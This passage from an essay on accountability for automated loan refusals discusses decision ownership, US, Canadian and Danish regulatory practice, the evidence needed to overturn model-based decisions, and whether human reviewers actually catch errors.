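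Few lenders would enjoy sending the sentence about the unread file. They can avoid it by having their officers read the files.

### Who owns which decision

The manager who signs that letter is answering for choices that other people made. The lender therefore has to settle who owns each choice, and what that person must be able to explain:

| Choice | Possible owner | What the owner should be able to answer |
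|---|---|---|
| Target | Head of lending | Why predict this outcome, and what does it leave out? |
| Threshold | Credit committee | Why 20%, and whose costs does that count? |
| Model | Head of analytics, with a separate reviewer | How often is it wrong, and about whom? |
| Individual decision | Loan officer | What did you read, and why did you follow or override the score? |
| Reply to the applicant | Customer manager | How do you know that this is why we refused her? |

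Under full automation, no officer decides the individual case, so whoever authorised the automation should answer for the decision. Whoever explains a refusal needs the right to get records from everyone else involved, and the right to reopen the case if those records don't support the refusal. The German bank's consultants had to explain refusals without either right.

Some regulators already ask for part of this. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect in May 2027 for the banks and insurers that Canada's federal regulator supervises, defines separate roles for a model's owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user. The owner coordinates the work and must state the model's purpose and how people will use its outputs. The approver authorises the model's use, and the review must be independent of development. These roles cover responsibility for the model well, and arguably for the target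 and the threshold, but none of their definitions mentions answering a customer.

### When a supplier holds the evidence

A lender that buys its predictions may have none of the model's data or code. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies, accepts that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still advises banks to learn how a bought model works and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The Canadian guideline also covers bought models. *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), a note by the law firm Torys, warns that many AI suppliers may not yet have the validation and reporting the guideline calls for.

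To write the letter above, the lender needs the feature values that the supplier used, a label for the model version, notice when the version changes, and the right to run altered records through the old version for as long as applicants can complain. It does not need the supplier's code, so the supplier can provide all of this and keep its formula secret. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse, though it would be a better reason to refuse unlimited runs, from which a rival could work out much of the model. The lender has to ask for these things before it signs the contract, since a supplier has little reason to retrieve an old version for a customer who has already paid.

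### What banks and a Danish agency do

US bank supervisors publish guidance on "model risk", which the Federal Reserve defines as potential harm to a bank's finances from its models. The April 2026 guidance replaced rules from 2011 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends an inventory of models, clear roles, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to get things changed. But a bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, and the guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a matching notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

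In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, announced a framework for the agency's examiners. The framework covers credit decisions and directs examiners to check who monitors a system and who is accountable for it. It also suggests matching controls to the consequences of a failure, so a simple agent that can start payments might need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, so the lender's ordinary model would still come under the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own version. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting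 AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions examiners may ask and documents they may request.

These rules mostly cover models rather than individual decisions. The Canadian guideline comes closest to helping the applicant because it asks institutions to keep retired models in their inventories for a reasonable period, but an inventory entry is not a working copy of the model. A bank could follow the American guidance in full and still be unable to tell whether an officer had opened the applicant's file.

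The Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and checks their filings, pays more attention to individual decisions. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network the authority uses to find missing signatures on the documents people submit to found a company. Nobody can explain the network's outputs, but the authority rejects a document only after a case worker has looked at it. If the founder calls to ask why, the case worker can say, "I have looked at the document. It isn't signed." The reason is true, the case worker acted on it, and the founder can check it.

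This works because a person can see whether a signature is there. A loan officer can't see whether an applicant will default, so the same arrangement would not give the lender as good a reason. The authority recognises this difference. Case workers can't tell at a glance whether a company is fraudulent, so to flag companies that may be, the authority avoided neural networks and chose a type of model that could show case workers the most important factors. Staff reported that such choices usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

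Some of the authority's other practices would also help a lender. A steering committee decides whether a model goes into use. The authority doesn't let models learn while in use, so each one stays the same until the data scientists retrain it. This makes outputs easier to trace, but models go out of date. One case worker remembered a time when many bakeries committed fraud, and said that it no longer made sense to look for bakeries. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes how the authority watches for this kind of drift. It uses Nagbøl and Müller's *X-RAI* framework, which has separate parts for clarifying a model's impact, planning and supporting its evaluation, and retraining it. The 2024 version of the framework came out of six years of joint work with the authority.

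Case workers can also change a fraud model's threshold or switch the model off, and a manager thought this had done much to win their support. Two companies with the same score might therefore be treated differently in different weeks, so the record has to include the threshold that applied on the day. Staff check signatures only on documents that the network classified as incomplete or with low confidence, so a missing signature would pass if the network classified the document as complete with high confidence. Asatiani and colleagues relied mostly on interviews with staff, and one of the researchers had worked at the authority, so their study is better evidence of how the arrangement works than of how many errors it catches.

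### What it takes to overturn a decision

Records help the applicant only if she can use them to get a wrong decision changed. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should be enough for that, and begin by defining a correct decision. Adapted to the loan, with *τ* for the threshold, their definitions are:

| Decision | The lender declines if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | $y = 1$ | She would in fact default |
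| Epistemically correct | $p(x) > \tau$ | The true default rate among people with her true features is above 20% |
| Actual | $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$ | The model's estimate, from the features in her file, is above 20% |

The actual decision can be wrong by either standard. If her true risk is 26%, declining her is epistemically correct, but there is a 74% chance that she would have repaid, which would make the decision normatively incorrect. Both definitions take the lender's own standards as given, so they don't help someone who thinks that the 20% cutoff is too strict or that the lender chose the wrong target.

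Freiesleben and colleagues prove that standard explanations, even combined with sound common sense, reveal at most an error somewhere near a loan applicant's case. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that she would have got the loan if her card use had been one percentage point lower. People that similar should surely get the same decision, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake may be the approval at the lower card use, in which case the lender was right to refuse her.

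LIME has a similar limit. It might show that a higher income raises the predicted risk for people like her, which looks like a mistake. If it is, some of the model's estimates for people like her are wrong, but correcting them might only move hers from 26% to 25%. Anchors, which are rules that nearly always lead to the same decision in similar cases, can conflict with a common-sense rule such as "anyone with this salary should get a loan". If the common-sense rule is right, at least one decision in the cases both rules cover is wrong, though not necessarily hers. Common sense can also be mistaken, because very high incomes sometimes come with unstable self-employment.

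They think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Analysts make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the lender builds 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would approve her. If refusal is epistemically correct, 30 models are wrong, and otherwise 70 are. So the chance that a randomly chosen model gets her case wrong is at least

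$$\min(0.70,\ 0.30) = 0.30.$$

This assumes that her recorded features are right and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The minimum can never exceed one half, so multiplicity alone cannot prove that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Multiplicity seems a good reason to review the application but a weak reason to reverse the refusal automatically. The lender could also average the 100 predictions and check whether the result is above 20%.

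An applicant has a much stronger case if the lender used a wrong feature value. If she proves that she has had her account for nine years, the same model predicts 18%, and the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data the lender used and to try a limited number of alternative inputs. This in effect lets the applicant re-run the model, and the results are counterfactual explanations. Because these explanations tell her which facts are worth checking, they are more useful for contesting a decision than the paper's title suggests.

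The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which consists of facts the model has no field for. A student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts, and the applicant could produce her account records from abroad. If those records put her among the recent arrivals with a risk of 6%, the lender should approve her, even though its model worked perfectly on the features it had. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than those based on less, but the proof assumes the best possible predictions in both cases. In practice, a person has to use judgement to weigh the foreign records, and bail judges who overrode an algorithm mostly did no better than chance.

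New evidence can also go against the applicant. A reviewer who opens her file may refuse her because of the letter about her other loan. The reviewer should record this as a new decision and keep the original reason on record.

### Does human review correct mistakes?

Laws and company policies often assume that a human reviewer will catch the software's errors, but in the studies described earlier, radiologists, doctors and recruiters often followed wrong suggestions. The results were more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a software fault, some of the risk scores they saw were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's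 permission to override it.

The call workers could notice when a score did not fit because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. A loan reviewer who sees only the 26% and the two features behind it has no other information to check the prediction against. Asatiani and colleagues mention an Australian system that calculated welfare debts from two incompatible sources of data. The government had removed people from the process, and the system sent citizens incorrect demands. Staff might have caught some of these demands if they had checked them, but they did not know that the sources were incompatible, so they might also have approved many.

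A lender can measure whether its reviewers help by tracking defaults among the borrowers whose refusals they reversed. At the lender's usual costs, reversals save money if fewer than 20% of these borrowers default. Suppose reviewers reverse 100 refusals of applicants with a predicted default risk of 26%. The lender loses 30 units if they choose at random, but saves 25 if they find applicants whose real risk is 15%. The share of refusals reversed doesn't show whether reviewers help, because a high share could come from careful reviewers or lenient ones.

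### Judging people by how they decided

How the lender judges its officers will affect how carefully they decide. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that having to explain oneself improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose opinion they don't know. The audience must also be well informed and care about both accuracy and how they decided. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who learn about the audience only after deciding mostly defend what they did.

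Officers who are asked for reasons only after a complaint are therefore likely to defend their decisions. A lender would do better to tell them beforehand that someone will question a random sample of their decisions, including approvals, and to keep them from learning whether that person likes the model. In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

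Judging each decision by its result would be unfair, because 18 of every 100 borrowers whom the lender correctly approves at a predicted risk of 18% will default. An officer who gets into trouble for each default will learn to refuse everybody near the threshold. But results become informative over many decisions. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, those held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their methods. The methods group was better at sharing useful knowledge. A lender could reasonably judge single decisions by what the officer read and considered, and a year of an officer's overrides by how many of the borrowers repaid.

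### When records become a ritual

Every arrangement described here can turn into a formality. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations often set up checks that reassure people without examining much, and Heilbrunn warns that human oversight can become symbolic once software has determined the outcome. An officer who must write grounds for 60 refusals a day will soon use the same sentence for all of them. The lender would then have a complete set of records that don't show why any application was refused. This might be worse than having no records, because managers would trust the records they had.

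The lender can check for this by comparing a sample of written grounds with the logs and looking for officers who cite documents they never opened. Reading the records alone will not expose it, since people can explain choices they never made in as much detail as choices they did. The lender can also slip test files into the reviewers' queue, each with a planted mistake such as an account history that contradicts the bank statement, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 5 out of 50, the lender should stop telling applicants that a human review protects them from errors.

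Someone also has to want to know why the lender refused people. A manager who would rather not know is unlikely to plant test files, and thorough records can give applicants grounds to sue. So a person or body that does not share the manager's interests probably needs to do these checks. This could be an internal auditor who reports to the board, or a regulator that can request ten records at random and fine the lender if the letters do not match them.
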